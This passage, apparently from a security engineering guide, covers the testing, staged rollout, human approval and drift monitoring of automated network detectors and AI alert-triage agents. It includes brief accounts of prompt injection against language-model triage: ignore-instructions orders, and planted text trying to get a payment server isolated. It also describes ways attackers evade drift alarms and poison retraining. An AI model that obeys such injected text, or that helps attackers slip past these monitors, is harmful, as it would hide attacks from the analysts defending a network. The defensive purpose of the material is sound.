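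Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions never worked in the labelling task, although a stand-in program based on older research had predicted a 92 percent success rate against the weakest defence. The team should therefore test the model it will use and include adaptive attacks with less obvious hostile text. It should also let the agent search the logs itself, as *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) does in a benchmark that starts each case from a single alert.

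Fixed rules outside the model can limit how many attacks it hides from analysts. In Canale's simulation, language models removed 90 percent of the false alarms they saw, but they also removed every alert for 31 to 44 percent of the attacks. Canale then added rules that sent the riskiest alerts directly to analysts and let Gemini 4 close others only when it stated a confidence of at least 0.9. Of 127 detected attacks, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's answers, and the model hid none of the other 25. On three new simulated networks, however, it hid four attacks.

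Canale also had an attacker revise cover stories over four rounds to hide seven attacks, but all seven stayed in the analysts' queue. With only seven attempts, the attacker's true success rate could be as high as 35 percent. The risk-based rules were much more useful than the confidence limit, which had no effect on some smaller models Canale trained because they output a confidence of 0.9 every time.

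Automatic containment was faster but stopped fewer attacks: 17 at a median of 8.9 minutes, compared with 32 at 28.7 minutes when a person reviewed every alert. Reviewing every alert required 76 reviews a day instead of six. Two of the 16 automatic actions a day hit harmless activity, so 87.5 percent were correct, slightly below the 90 percent threshold for blocking on the invented network. Security staff interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) wanted language models to support incident response, with people keeping final responsibility.

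Companies can also limit which commands an agent may give. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a system in which the model chooses from a fixed list of actions, and separate software checks the details before running them. This prevents the model from inventing a command, but a request to isolate the payment server could still pass if "isolate" is on the list and the server is a valid machine name. The team should plant hostile text that tries to get the payment server isolated, then check whether the protected list stops the command even when the model requests it.

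## Trial running and human approval before full automation

A detector that has passed tests on recorded traffic, altered attacks and a copy of the network has never interrupted a real user, so the company can give it control in stages. The detector first runs in shadow mode, where it only records what it would have done. Next, it recommends actions that a person must approve. It then acts automatically on a few low-risk machines before the company extends this to others.

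The criteria below are invented for a network with 2,000 computers.

| Stage | Start when | Move on when | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The model, threshold and response have passed their gates | Would-be false blocks stay within the limits for four weeks, including a month-end | False blocks on the company's own traffic |
| Approval | Trained staff are on duty day and night | Analysts decide 95% of cases within ten minutes and reject at least 27 of 30 planted errors | Whether analysts keep up and notice mistakes |
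| Automatic action on 100 workstations | Every shift has practised undoing an action | For 60 days, no healthy workstation loses its connection to a quarantine, and staff learn of every false block within 15 minutes | How users, software and attackers react |
| Wider use, on 500 workstations and then all of them | The previous group has met its marks | There is no further stage, and exceeding a limit sends the detector back to approval | Rare problems, and whether staff cope at full size |

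A 60-day trial on 100 workstations provides 6,000 machine-days of data. If the detector makes no errors in that time, the rule of three supports a rate of at most one false quarantine per 2,000 machine-days, or one a day across the network's 2,000 computers. Shadow mode on all 2,000 collects as much data in three days, so it is much better for measuring the error rate. The small trial is mainly useful for finding out how people and software respond when the detector can act.

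### What shadow mode shows and misses

Four weeks of shadow running on the invented network cover 280 million flows. The limit of 89 false blocks a day would allow about 2,500 in that time. For each one, the detector should record the full action it would have taken, including the block's target and duration, so staff can work out who would have lost service.

The count can still be too high or too low. If 500 connections go to one address, shadow mode may record 500 would-be blocks where a single real block would have covered them all. Shadow mode can also undercount, because a program that loses its connection may retry every few seconds and turn one false block into hundreds. The team should therefore count affected machines and services as well as flows.

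Shadow mode doesn't show how users or attackers would react to a real block. An employee whose upload fails might switch to a personal phone, where the company's sensors can't detect the transfer. A real block prompts an attacker to try something else, but in shadow mode the original attack continues. Older defences can also block traffic before it reaches the new detector, so a company that plans to remove them should place the new detector where it receives the same traffic they do.

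The team should keep the threshold fixed throughout the trial. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly a good setting can fail. The researchers, who work at the security company CrowdStrike, trained a language model on eight weeks of Windows alerts that analysts had labelled. They used the next two weeks of alerts to choose thresholds, then tested on the following week's 42,686 alerts.

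Analysts said they would be comfortable with automatic closing if 98 percent of the closed alerts were harmless. The chosen threshold met that target exactly on the two weeks of data used to set it, but in the test week only 90.8 percent of the alerts it closed were harmless and the other 9.2 percent were malicious. The threshold for marking alerts as malicious was almost as accurate in the test week as before, at 98.9 percent correct compared with 99.0 percent. These results support using the model to move alerts up the queue but not to close them.

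CrowdStrike's summary of the research, *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage*, reports that the system closed 64.8 percent of harmless alerts in the test at 98 percent precision. The paper itself reports 90.8 percent precision for the same result. A buyer should ask whether a vendor measured precision on the data used to set the threshold or on later data.

### Approval modes in current products

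Many products let customers choose how much the software may do alone. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes full automation, which Microsoft recommends, and semi-automation, in which some actions wait for approval. Microsoft's *Configure automated investigation and remediation capabilities* advises against turning automation off because this weakens security. Microsoft already favoured automation in January 2021, when *Automation defaults are changing* (israelcohen, 2021), a post on its Defender blog, announced that customers who had opted into public previews would move from approval to full automation by default.

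The security company Darktrace offers a "Human Confirmation" mode and a fully autonomous one, and customers can limit automatic action to certain times, devices or events. Darktrace says many organisations switch to the autonomous mode within weeks, but this doesn't show whether they measured the detector's errors first. D3 Security lets customers choose among four modes for each class of alert and adds approval requirements for individual actions. This is closer to the control needed before full automation, because a company can automate a brief block while still requiring approval to isolate a server.

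Stellar Cyber's *Alert Auto Triage*, the documentation for its alert-sorting product, advises customers to start with critical alerts, review the verdicts for a week and then expand. This makes sense while analysts read every verdict, since they would investigate critical alerts anyway. But critical alerts would be a poor place to start closing alerts automatically, because a mistake could hide a serious attack. A week may contain too few real attacks to estimate how many the product misses.

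The companies publish impressive figures that measure different things:

- To calculate the 99 percent precision it claims for containment, Microsoft combines expert review with the output of machine-learning models, so software partly grades software.
- CrowdStrike reports that its Charlotte AI product agreed with the company's own analysts more than 98 percent of the time, and presents this as proof of accuracy.
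- Rapid7 (2025) puts "99.93% accuracy" in a headline, but the text calls the same number a "benign alert closure rate". A product could close nearly all harmless alerts and still close many malicious ones.
- Help Net Security's *Blackpoint AI SOC Agent autonomously contains identity-based attacks* reports that Blackpoint's agent contains account attacks in under two minutes on average. The announcement calls these threats "high-confidence" but gives no error rate.

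In an article about sorting reports of software flaws, Splunk asks what a request for "99% confidence" means. The number could refer to the model's agreement with a reviewer, its correct verdicts on a test set or its rating of itself. Only counting correct verdicts on cases like the buyer's own can show whether a detector meets its pass mark.

### How many cases people can review

Suppose the defence on the invented network merges related alerts and still sends analysts 1,000 cases a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes about 83 hours. Twelve analysts who each spend seven hours a day on cases have 84 hours, so they finish with 40 minutes to spare. If a faulty software update adds 500 cases in one day, the extra work takes about 42 hours, and the team would need about two months to clear it at 40 minutes a day.

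Five minutes may be much too optimistic. Khanna and colleagues put a review at around an hour per detection, and at that rate the same 1,000 cases would need about 143 analysts. Review time depends on what the analyst has to decide. Approving a 30-minute block on one connection takes less investigation than approving the isolation of a server, so the team should time reviews separately for each action during the approval stage.

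Canale measures how many simulated attacks each system finds when analysts have time for only ten false positives a day. Signatures found 73 percent of attacks if analysts could handle 4,640 false positives a day, but only 1 percent within a limit of 100. Systems that combined weak signals did far better, and the best of them found 71 percent within the limit of ten. Making the simulated company ten times larger without raising the limit halved the share of attacks found. Human approval that works during a pilot can therefore fail when the detector covers the whole company, which is a good reason to expand in steps and measure the approval queue at each one.

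The team also needs a rule for cases that nobody reviews in time. If they expire without action, the company will miss attacks when the queue is long. If the system approves them automatically, the company has full automation whenever reviewers fall behind, even if its policy requires human approval.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Having a person approve every action is a safeguard only if that person rejects the wrong ones. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it, is an obvious risk when the machine is usually right. If 99 percent of recommendations are correct, an analyst who approves all of them without reading them is also right 99 percent of the time and clears the queue fastest.

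Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from handling too many alerts, especially false ones. It can lead analysts to approve actions carelessly or dismiss real attacks.

A study by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, compared analysts who had AI help with analysts who worked alone. In two scenarios, the assisted analysts were 22 and 29 percent more accurate and finished 45 and 61 percent faster. The unassisted analysts' reports became 27 percent less detailed during the study, while the assisted group's reports stayed as detailed as before. This difference is consistent with fatigue and is decent evidence that software can reduce it. The chief executive of Dropzone AI, which sells such software, promoted the results, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

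Average accuracy can't show whether analysts have automation bias, though, because it mixes cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. An assistant that is usually right can raise the average while making analysts less accurate on the cases it gets wrong, which are the ones the company wants a reviewer for.

The team can measure automation bias by taking 100 cases in which the detector's recommendation is wrong, showing the recommendation to half the analysts and hiding it from the rest. If analysts get 85 percent right without the recommendation and 60 percent right with it, automation bias has lowered their accuracy by 25 percentage points. Planting wrong recommendations in the normal queue is a more realistic test, because analysts are as busy and tired as usual. The system must intercept any planted action that an analyst approves, so that the test doesn't disconnect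 anyone. If analysts reject 27 of 30 planted recommendations, the team can claim with 95 percent confidence that they reject at least about 76 percent of such errors.

Suppose the detector recommends 889 blocks on a typical day, of which 89 are false. If analysts reject 60 percent of the false ones, they prevent 53 false blocks and approve 36. If they also wrongly reject 5 percent of the 800 correct ones, they let 40 malicious flows through. A company can't assume that adding a reviewer makes the system safer, because that depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. These figures also leave out the analysts' time and the delay caused by review.

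Reviewers are more useful when they see the original evidence before the detector's recommendation, at least for a sample of cases. They also need enough time to investigate and must not be penalized for rejecting a recommendation that turns out to be right.

### What 99.7 percent agreement means

In an announcement for the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Stellar Cyber said trials of its alert-sorting software had covered 138,475 alerts over 124 days. The software reached the same verdict as human analysts 99.7% of the time, according to the announcement, which appears in Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber’s Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time*. The announcement describes the study as independent but names no outside researcher.

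It is unclear who measured the results. The announcement attributes the findings to "customer-submitted" reports written at the end of each trial, but Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* says that customers received the reports and that Stellar Cyber evaluated the alerts. If the company wrote the reports and customers only passed them on, the study is not independent.

The software also reached far fewer verdicts than the headline suggests. According to the second article, it closed 8,047 alerts as false positives, 64 percent of all its verdicts, and escalated another 1,875. That percentage implies about 12,500 verdicts, or 9 percent of the 138,475 alerts. The announcement applies the 64 percent to all the alerts, which would mean about 88,600 closures, eleven times the number reported.

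A usage limit may explain part of the gap. An earlier version of Stellar Cyber's *Alert Auto Triage* capped automatic analysis at 40 runs per organisation per day and gave priority to critical cases. If the trials ran under that limit, the verdicts came from an unusual selection of alerts.

Even when agreement is counted correctly, a high rate doesn't show that the software is accurate. If ten of 1,000 alerts are attacks and the software closes all 1,000 as harmless, it misses every attack. An analyst who reviews its verdicts and correctly overrules three still misses seven, yet the two agree on 997 alerts, or 99.7 percent.

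The order of review matters too. Stellar Cyber's documentation says the software classifies alerts before analysts review them, and analysts can then confirm or override its verdicts. If the trials worked this way, automation bias could have raised the agreement rate, particularly if the company counted unchallenged verdicts as agreement. Splunk describes a process for software flaws in which two reviews have to finish before anyone compares them. A vendor could do the same with alerts, then have a third person settle the disagreements and investigate a random sample of the cases where both reviews agreed.

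An agreement rate of 99.7 percent on 12,500 verdicts leaves about 38 disagreements, and a buyer should ask to see all of them. If most were harmless alerts that the software escalated, they wasted some time. If most were attacks whose alerts it closed, they would be a strong reason not to let it close alerts alone. Stellar Cyber itself keeps a human review step, and a company representative told Help Net Security that one missed call "could compound into a disastrous incident."

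### Whether attacks are too fast for approval

Vendors often argue that attackers now do serious damage before a person can respond, so requiring approval amounts to letting the attack succeed. Google Cloud (2026) even calls "human-speed triage obsolete".

CrowdStrike (2026) reports that in 2025 criminals took an average of 29 minutes to move from their first foothold to other machines. The fastest did so in 27 seconds, and in one intrusion data theft began within four minutes. The 29-minute average leaves time for a five-minute review if an analyst is free, but not for a review that takes an hour.

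Google Cloud bases its claim on a different figure, from *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a report by its incident-response business Mandiant. In cases where one group breaks in and hands access to another, the median time to the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. But a hand-off isn't yet damage, and it is so quick partly because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that only 9 percent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations involved such a hand-off, so the figure is a poor basis for a claim about attacks in general.

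Other attacks last for days or weeks. Mandiant found that the median time attackers stayed on a network before discovery rose from 11 to 14 days, largely because of espionage and North Koreans working undercover as IT staff. Sophos, another security company, found a median of three days, and 3.4 hours for attackers to reach the server that manages a company's accounts. Its data came from 661 cases between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware activity peaks outside business hours* (2026). When discovery takes days, removing a ten-minute approval hardly changes the outcome, and better detection would help much more. These figures come from cases that security firms handled, so they may not represent attacks that companies stopped early or never noticed.

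Sophos found that attackers launched 88 percent of ransomware, which locks up files for payment, outside business hours. A 40-hour working week leaves 76 percent of all hours outside it, so even a mild preference for nights and weekends would produce that figure. But a company whose approvers work only in the daytime would still have nobody to approve a response to most of these attacks. Keeping one approver on duty at all times takes about five people working 35 hours a week each, before allowing for holidays and illness.

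A fast automatic action helps only if it is correct and stops the attack. In Canale's simulation, automatic containment stopped fewer attacks than human reviewers did, and most automated defenders in the Swedish test did more harm than they prevented. The evidence supports automatic action against some fast attacks, but not removing human approval from every action.

### Automating the narrow actions first

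A company can address the objection that human approval is too slow by automating narrow, reversible actions and requiring approval for the rest. *Governing Autonomous Response*, training material from the security firm Vijilan, recommends that a system first observe or make recommendations, then take the "narrowest, most reversible actions" on its own, such as suspending a session or isolating a computer. Isolating a computer is a narrow action for an office laptop but not for a payment server, so a company has to classify each action together with its target.

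A temporary automatic action can also give analysts time to decide what to do. The detector might immediately block one connection for 30 minutes and prompt an analyst to extend or lift the block. An attacker loses the connection within seconds, and a false block expires by itself. Similarly, Microsoft's "contain user" action temporarily restricts what a suspicious account can do on protected computers without disabling the account everywhere.

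This compromise works less well against an attacker who controls several machines and can switch to another when one connection fails. Stopping such an attack may require a broad action that still needs approval. The company can agree in advance on when one person may act immediately, such as when ransomware appears to be spreading to many machines at once.

### What it costs to wait

A long trial can also do harm if the detector is good, because attacks can continue while its recommendations wait for approval. Darktrace describes a customer whose software was in Human Confirmation mode when it detected a suspicious download. The software recommended a block, but nobody applied it, and the infected device went on to contact the attacker's server. Darktrace chose this case to promote its product, and one success doesn't show how many of its other recommendations would have cut off legitimate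 work. But the harm was real, and a test that counts only false blocks would miss it.

A company can estimate the cost of delaying automatic blocking. Suppose that with its present defences it expects two serious intrusions a year at $1 million each, and automatic blocking would prevent half of that loss. Each month of waiting costs about $83,000. If shadow mode suggests that false blocks would cost $20,000 a month, another month of trial running has a net cost of $63,000 and needs to produce evidence worth that much. If false blocks would cost $150,000 a month, waiting saves money and the company should fix the detector first.

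These estimates are rough because serious intrusions are rare, but they give the company a reason to set a decision date for each stage. On that date, the company should approve the automated action, refuse it, or name the evidence still missing and how long collecting it will take. It can also approve each action separately. For example, a detector that has met its target for brief blocks on workstations can start making them while the company is still collecting evidence on quarantine.

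## Which changes should trigger a new test

A gate result applies to the model, threshold and response that the team tested, on the network as it was at the time. Any of these can change within days of the detector getting the power to act. A re-test trigger is an event or measurement after which the detector must pass a gate again. The company should write down its triggers in advance, because people eager to release an update can easily persuade themselves that it is too small to need a new test.

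| Kind of trigger | Examples | Tests to repeat | Power to suspend meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the system | New model, training data, features, threshold or software | All gates for a new model; false blocks, scores and evasion for a new threshold; response tests for new software | None, if the old version can keep acting while the new one runs in shadow mode |
| Change around the system | New sensor, network layout or business application | False blocks on the company's own traffic; target and reach of each response | Automatic action on the affected machines or traffic |
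| Change in the threat | A new evasion method or attack family | Evasion tests with the new method; detection of the new family | Automatic closing of low-scoring alerts |
| Measured failure | False blocks over the limit, shifting scores, lost calibration, missed test attacks | The failed test first, then every gate the repair could affect | Blocking and quarantine if false blocks have risen; automatic closing of alerts if missed attacks have |

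The last column depends on which mistake the company is worried about. If false blocks have risen, the company should send traffic the detector would have blocked to analysts until the detector passes the test again. If the detector is missing more attacks, the company should stop treating low scores as a reason to ignore traffic. It should leave blocking on, because turning it off would let through the attacks the detector still catches.

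A new threshold needs fewer tests than a new model. The team can recalculate the false positive rate from stored scores in minutes, but it still has to repeat the evasion tests. Raising the blocking threshold from 0.98 to 0.99, for example, makes evasion easier because an attacker's traffic only has to score below 0.99 to avoid being blocked.

Measured failures should also have numerical thresholds that trigger action. On the invented network, the company might suspend blocking at once if analysts confirm 300 false blocks in a day, and order a re-test if the daily average over a week exceeds the limit of 89. The first rule limits the damage from a sudden fault, and the second catches a slow decline without requiring a re-test after every busy afternoon.

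### Two updates that caused outages

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its Windows customers a small file of rules describing suspicious behaviour. It released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). In those 78 minutes the file crashed computers at hospitals, airlines and many other organisations. Microsoft estimated that it affected about 8.5 million devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

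CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a rule type whose definition listed 21 inputs, when the software on each computer supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software did not need to read it. One of the July rules required a specific value there, so the software tried to read a 21st input that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

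Several checks could have caught this. All 12 automated test cases accepted any value in the 21st field. A separate program that validated new rules was built on the assumption that the software would supply all 21 values. Nobody ran the July rules in the component that would interpret them on customers' computers, and the company did not release them in stages. It relied on a stress test from March, the validation program and four earlier rules of the same type that had caused no trouble. The March test was evidence only about rules that accepted any value in the 21st field.

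CrowdStrike says it then corrected the number of inputs, made the software check for missing values, and added tests that require a specific value in every field. It says it also began testing each new rule before release and sending rules to successively larger groups of computers. The company's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that the software can now detect repeated crashes and switch itself to a safe mode, and that customers can stay on a chosen version of the rules.

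The faulty file was separate from CrowdStrike's machine-learning models. CrowdStrike shipped those models in full software releases, which already went to its own machines first and then to early adopters. If only new models had triggered a test, the July update would not have been tested.

Cloudflare's failure on 18 November 2025 involved a machine-learning detector, but a database change caused it. Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, and one of its models scores each request for signs that it came from a bot. Every few minutes, the company sends its whole network a new file listing the features the model uses. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed a database's access permissions, which made the query that builds the file return duplicate entries (Cloudflare, 2025). The model normally used about 60 features, but the new file exceeded the software's limit of 200.

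Customers on the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic-handling software got error pages. On the older version, every request received a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have blocked many real visitors. The first errors reached customers at 11:28, and an automated test detected them three minutes later. Some parts of the database still produced good files, so the network kept recovering and failing again, which led the engineers to suspect a large attack at first. They stopped new files at 14:24 and had restored most traffic by 14:30 using an older file.

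The company had treated the file as trusted because its own systems produced it, and the software had no safe way to handle a file it couldn't load. In *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published that December, Cloudflare explained that new software had to pass several checks before it reached the whole network, while configuration changes, including this file, went everywhere within seconds. A different configuration change had caused another outage on 5 December.

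In May, Cloudflare (2026) said it had finished the repairs. Configuration changes now go out gradually, with automatic rollback if the network's health declines. A machine that receives an unreadable file keeps using the previous one, or lets traffic through if it has none. The repairs needed testing too, since Cloudflare (2026) traced an outage on 20 February to a change, part of the same programme, that was meant to replace a risky manual process.

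Neither company's failure was caused by an attack, so evasion tests on the CrowdStrike rules or the Cloudflare model would not have revealed the faults. The test of how the system responds when the model is unavailable might have exposed Cloudflare's fault, if the testers had included a damaged feature file as a possible cause.

### What drift detection can notice

Even when no one releases an update, traffic or attacks can change in ways that make old test results less valid. This change is called drift. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes drift in attack detection as permanent and partly caused by adversaries, and points out that it affects ordinary traffic as well as attacks. Drift detection compares recent data with earlier data to find such changes.

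The simplest approach is to compare the model's current inputs with those it received during the gate. Suppose 70 percent of flows sent less than 10 kilobytes during the gate, but only 55 percent do this week, a gap of 0.15 at that size. A common measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest such gap at any size. With 10 million independent flows on each of two days, a distance of 0.0006 would be statistically significant, so the alarm should depend on how large the change is, not its statistical significance.

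Input comparisons also produce false alarms. In *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) set the alarm threshold for each monitor at the 95th percentile of calibration periods, so about one ordinary period in 20 would exceed it. A company that used this setting and checked every hour would get about one false alarm a day unless it waited for a second reading. A real change may also be harmless, such as a new backup schedule that the detector handles well.

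Comparing the model's scores gives more direct evidence about the decisions that matter. If the number of flows above the blocking threshold rises from 900 a day to 1,500, someone should investigate before users complain. But comparing the whole distribution of scores is almost useless for finding missed attacks, because all 1,000 malicious flows make up only 0.01 percent of the invented network's traffic. Even if all of them moved from a high score to a low one, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance would change by at most 0.0001, which is far too little to notice.

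Both comparisons can also miss a change in what the same inputs mean. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) gives the example of a new attack that invalidates the detector's old dividing line between attacks and harmless traffic. Data theft through the company's usual backup program could also go unnoticed, because it would change the inputs and scores very little.

Comparing the scores with analysts' later verdicts measures mistakes directly. It is the best way to notice lost calibration, which can be severe even when a model still ranks some attacks correctly, as Santillana found with VX-One. But the verdicts can come late. A verdict on a blocked connection may take a day, while the median intrusion in Mandiant's cases went undiscovered for two weeks. Analysts also label mostly what the detector flags, so an attack that it scores as harmless may never get a label.

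### Rejecting verdicts that look unfamiliar

Transcend, a method from 2017, compares a new case with past cases that had the label the model has just given it, so it doesn't need to wait for the new case's true label. Suppose the detector classifies a flow as harmless. Transcend measures how unusual the flow is for a harmless one, then counts how many of 1,000 stored harmless flows are at least as unusual. If 12 are, the flow's p-value is 12 ÷ 1,000, or 0.012. With a threshold of 0.05, the system would reject the classification and send the flow to an analyst or another tool.

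Conformal prediction assumes that new cases resemble old ones. Transcend uses the same mathematics to test that assumption, treating a very low p-value as a sign that it no longer holds.

In *Transcending Transcend*, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) introduced a faster successor called Transcendent. They found that the original test had combined two separate collections of Android apps, which made the drift unusually easy to detect. For a fairer test, they took 259,235 apps from one collection, trained a classifier on those from 2014 and tested it month by month on those from the next four years. Without rejection, the classifier's average F1 score was between 0.44 and 0.48. Among the verdicts that Transcendent kept, it was between 0.76 and 0.95, depending on the version. Rejecting verdicts by the classifier's own probabilities helped little, and in one version it lowered the average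 F1.

In two of the three versions, the classifier would have missed every malicious app among the rejected cases. Barbero and colleagues conclude from an F1 score of zero that every rejected verdict would have been wrong, but F1 doesn't count harmless apps that a classifier labels correctly. The score therefore can't show how many of those apps were sent to analysts unnecessarily.

The workload would be much larger on a network. Transcendent rejected an average of 26 apps a day, and Barbero and colleagues cite an estimate that a typical company can label 80. They tuned it to reject at most 15 percent of cases, which could mean 1.5 million flows a day on the invented network. A company could still track the rejection rate without investigating each flow. Barbero and colleagues recommend treating a rising rate as a sign that the model is getting worse, so a rise would be a sensible trigger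 for a new test.

Transcendent will miss a new attack whose features look like those of harmless traffic, because the attack's p-value will be high. The port scans that VX-One confidently labelled as normal may be attacks of this kind. A steady rejection rate is therefore weak evidence that the detector still catches the attacks it should.

### Planted attacks for silent failures

Companies tend to notice a rise in false blocks quickly. If the false positive rate on the invented network triples from 1 to 3 in 100,000, false blocks rise from 100 a day, already slightly over the limit, to 300. People lose connections and call the help desk, and analysts who review the blocks find that more than a quarter are mistakes, so the company will probably know within a day.

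Suppose the detection rate falls from 80 to 40 percent. The detector misses 600 malicious flows a day instead of 200, but nobody loses a connection. The only visible change is that correct blocks fall from 800 a day to 400, which managers may even welcome because it looks the same as a drop in attacks.

The company therefore needs a known number of attacks, which authorised testers can run on the live network at times the analysts don't expect. To imitate data theft, for example, they might upload a file of random data from a company workstation to an outside server that the company controls. The test succeeds only if the whole system takes the right action, so it can also reveal a failed sensor or a response command that never arrived.

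Suppose the testers plant 30 independent attacks a week, the detector normally catches 80 percent of them, and catching fewer than 20 triggers a re-test. The table shows how often this rule would trigger a re-test.

| True detection rate | Chance of a re-test in any one week |
|---|---|
| 80%, no decline | 2.6% |
| 70% | 27% |
| 50% | 95% |

The rule would trigger an unnecessary re-test about once every nine months. It would usually detect a large decline within a week, but would take nearly four weeks on average to detect a fall to 70 percent. If the 30 weekly attacks are split evenly among five families, each family is tested only six times a week, so the team should also total each family's results over several months.

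Planted attacks are only informative while they resemble real ones. If the testers always upload to the same server, its address stops being new to the network, and the detector loses a clue that a real theft would provide. If planted flows enter the training data, the detector may learn to recognise the tests when the flows are labelled as attacks, or to ignore real attacks when they are labelled as harmless. The testers should vary the attacks, keep all of them out of training and add new evasion methods as researchers or incident responders report them.

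### Detectors that change every day

Many vendors update their detectors at least daily, but a full set of gates takes months, including two months of later traffic and four weeks in shadow mode. One objection to re-testing every change is that it is impossible at this pace, and that delaying updates would leave customers exposed to new attacks.

Some evidence supports installing updates without testing each one first. When Fernández-Barrios and colleagues replayed 13 sequences of real traffic in time order, always installing the retrained model caused no net harm in any of them compared with never updating. In controlled experiments, some updates did harm, largely because the new model had to use the old one's method of scaling the features or had only a quarter as many training examples. Checking a new model before installing it helped in those cases but gave no average benefit when neither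 model was at a disadvantage.

These results are less reassuring for a detector that blocks traffic. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which can fall by just half a point when the false positive rate rises by one point. On the invented network, that one-point rise would add 100,000 false blocks a day. The researchers also warn that 13 replays can't establish how often harmful updates occur in live use.

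A company can test frequent updates in layers. Every update should first pass quick regression tests, which repeat cases with known answers to check that nothing has broken. For the blocking limit of 1 in 112,000, these could include known attacks, the evasions that earlier red teams found, and 336,000 independent harmless flows, none of which the detector may block. The team should replace some of the flows regularly, or engineers will gradually tune the detector to them.

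The team can also run the old and new versions on yesterday's traffic and investigate only the flows where they disagree. If the new version would block 40 flows that the old one allowed, an analyst who spends five minutes on each can check them all in under three and a half hours. Flows that only the old version would block also matter, because some may be attacks that the new one misses.

The next step is a limited release. Installing the update on 20 of the company's 2,000 computers for an hour would quickly reveal a fault that crashes every machine, as CrowdStrike's did. But it can't replace the tests on recorded traffic, because it would reveal very little about false blocks. Those 20 computers produce about 4,200 flows in an hour, so even if false blocks occurred at three times the permitted rate, the team would expect only about 0.1 false blocks in that time.

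Rolling back to the last version that worked limits the damage from whatever these checks miss. The team has to restore the model, features, calibration and threshold together, since an old threshold may be wrong for a new model's scores. It should practise rolling back on a machine that has failed. CrowdStrike withdrew its file in 78 minutes, but that alone could not repair computers stuck in a restart loop, and ten days later the company was still reporting how many were back online. The team also has to stop the source of the fault. At Cloudflare, restoring a good feature file would have achieved little if the database had replaced it with a bad one five minutes later.

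If each daily update is allowed to lower detection by half a percentage point, 30 updates could lower it by 15 points even if every one passes. The team should therefore compare each update with the last version that passed the full gates, as well as with the previous day's version. It should also put a frozen copy through the full gates on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months. That copy will be out of date by the time the results are ready, but the daily comparisons will show how far the current version has moved from it.

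If a vendor won't provide old versions or let customers delay an update, the buyer can't do much of this testing. It can still plant attacks and count false blocks, and it has good reason to limit what the detector can do automatically.

### Attackers who exploit drift and retraining

An attacker can try to stay below a drift alarm's threshold by changing traffic slowly. Suppose an anomaly detector flags any workstation that uploads over 20 percent more than it did the week before. An attacker who starts at 100 megabytes a day and adds 15 percent each week will be sending about 1.6 gigabytes a day after 20 weeks without triggering an alert. A network-wide monitor is unlikely to help, because one workstation supplies only 0.05 percent of the flows.

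Also comparing each week with a fixed reference from the last gate would catch this upload in the second week, when it reaches 132 percent of its starting level. Legitimate changes accumulate against a fixed reference too, so this comparison will produce more alarms to investigate. A person should approve each new reference, because an automatic reset would let the attacker start again from the new level.

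An attacker might also provoke a drift alarm, for example by flooding the network with odd traffic. Adaptive detectors often respond to an alarm by retraining on recent data, which would then include the attacker's traffic. Attackers normally can't tell whether their traffic will end up in the training data, but choosing when retraining happens makes this much more likely. The company can reduce the risk by investigating alarms before retraining, keeping the traffic that caused them out of the training data until someone has reviewed it, and testing the retrained model on data the attacker could not have influenced.

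Letting a detector label its own training data is risky even without an attacker. Barbero and colleagues tested DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that updates itself using its own labels. Its performance held steady for most of a two-year test, then deteriorated in the last four months as wrong labels produced a worse model, which produced more wrong labels.

The settings that control all this are targets too. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) lists ways to subvert a model without a sophisticated attack on its mathematics. An intruder could replace the saved model file, alter the data used in an update, or change the thresholds for taking action or retraining. The company should regularly check that the files and settings in use match those that passed the gate, and treat any unexplained difference as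 a security incident and a reason to re-test.

An attacker who knows that 300 false blocks in a day will suspend blocking may try to cause them. The company can limit what the attacker gains by suspending only the affected action on the affected service and keeping signature rules active. During the provocation tests, the team can trigger a suspension, immediately send a known attack and check what still stops it.

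## What official guidance asks for and who does the testing

The most detailed recent US guidance on using AI for network defence is *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft that NIST published in December 2025 as IR 8596. It covers much of the process for letting a detector act on traffic, including checking it before use and deciding when to switch it off, but leaves each company to set the pass marks.

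The draft builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, voluntary guidance that divides security work into 106 outcomes, such as "incidents are contained". Megas and colleagues give advice for each outcome in three columns: "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, "Defend" covers using AI for defence, and "Thwart" covers resisting attackers who use AI. A network detector belongs mainly under Defend.

Each entry also has a priority from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational), though the team says "foundational" doesn't mean low priority. The team calls these rankings subjective and expects companies to adjust them.

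### The Defend column

Six entries bear directly on whether a detector should be allowed to act, and each leaves the company with a decision to make.

| Entry | Priority | Advice | What the company still has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID.RA-05 | 2 | Make sure an AI defence is mature enough for its purpose before deploying it | What counts as mature for each action |
| ID.RA-06 | 2 | Define the conditions for disabling the AI's autonomy | The measurement and limit, such as 300 false blocks in a day |
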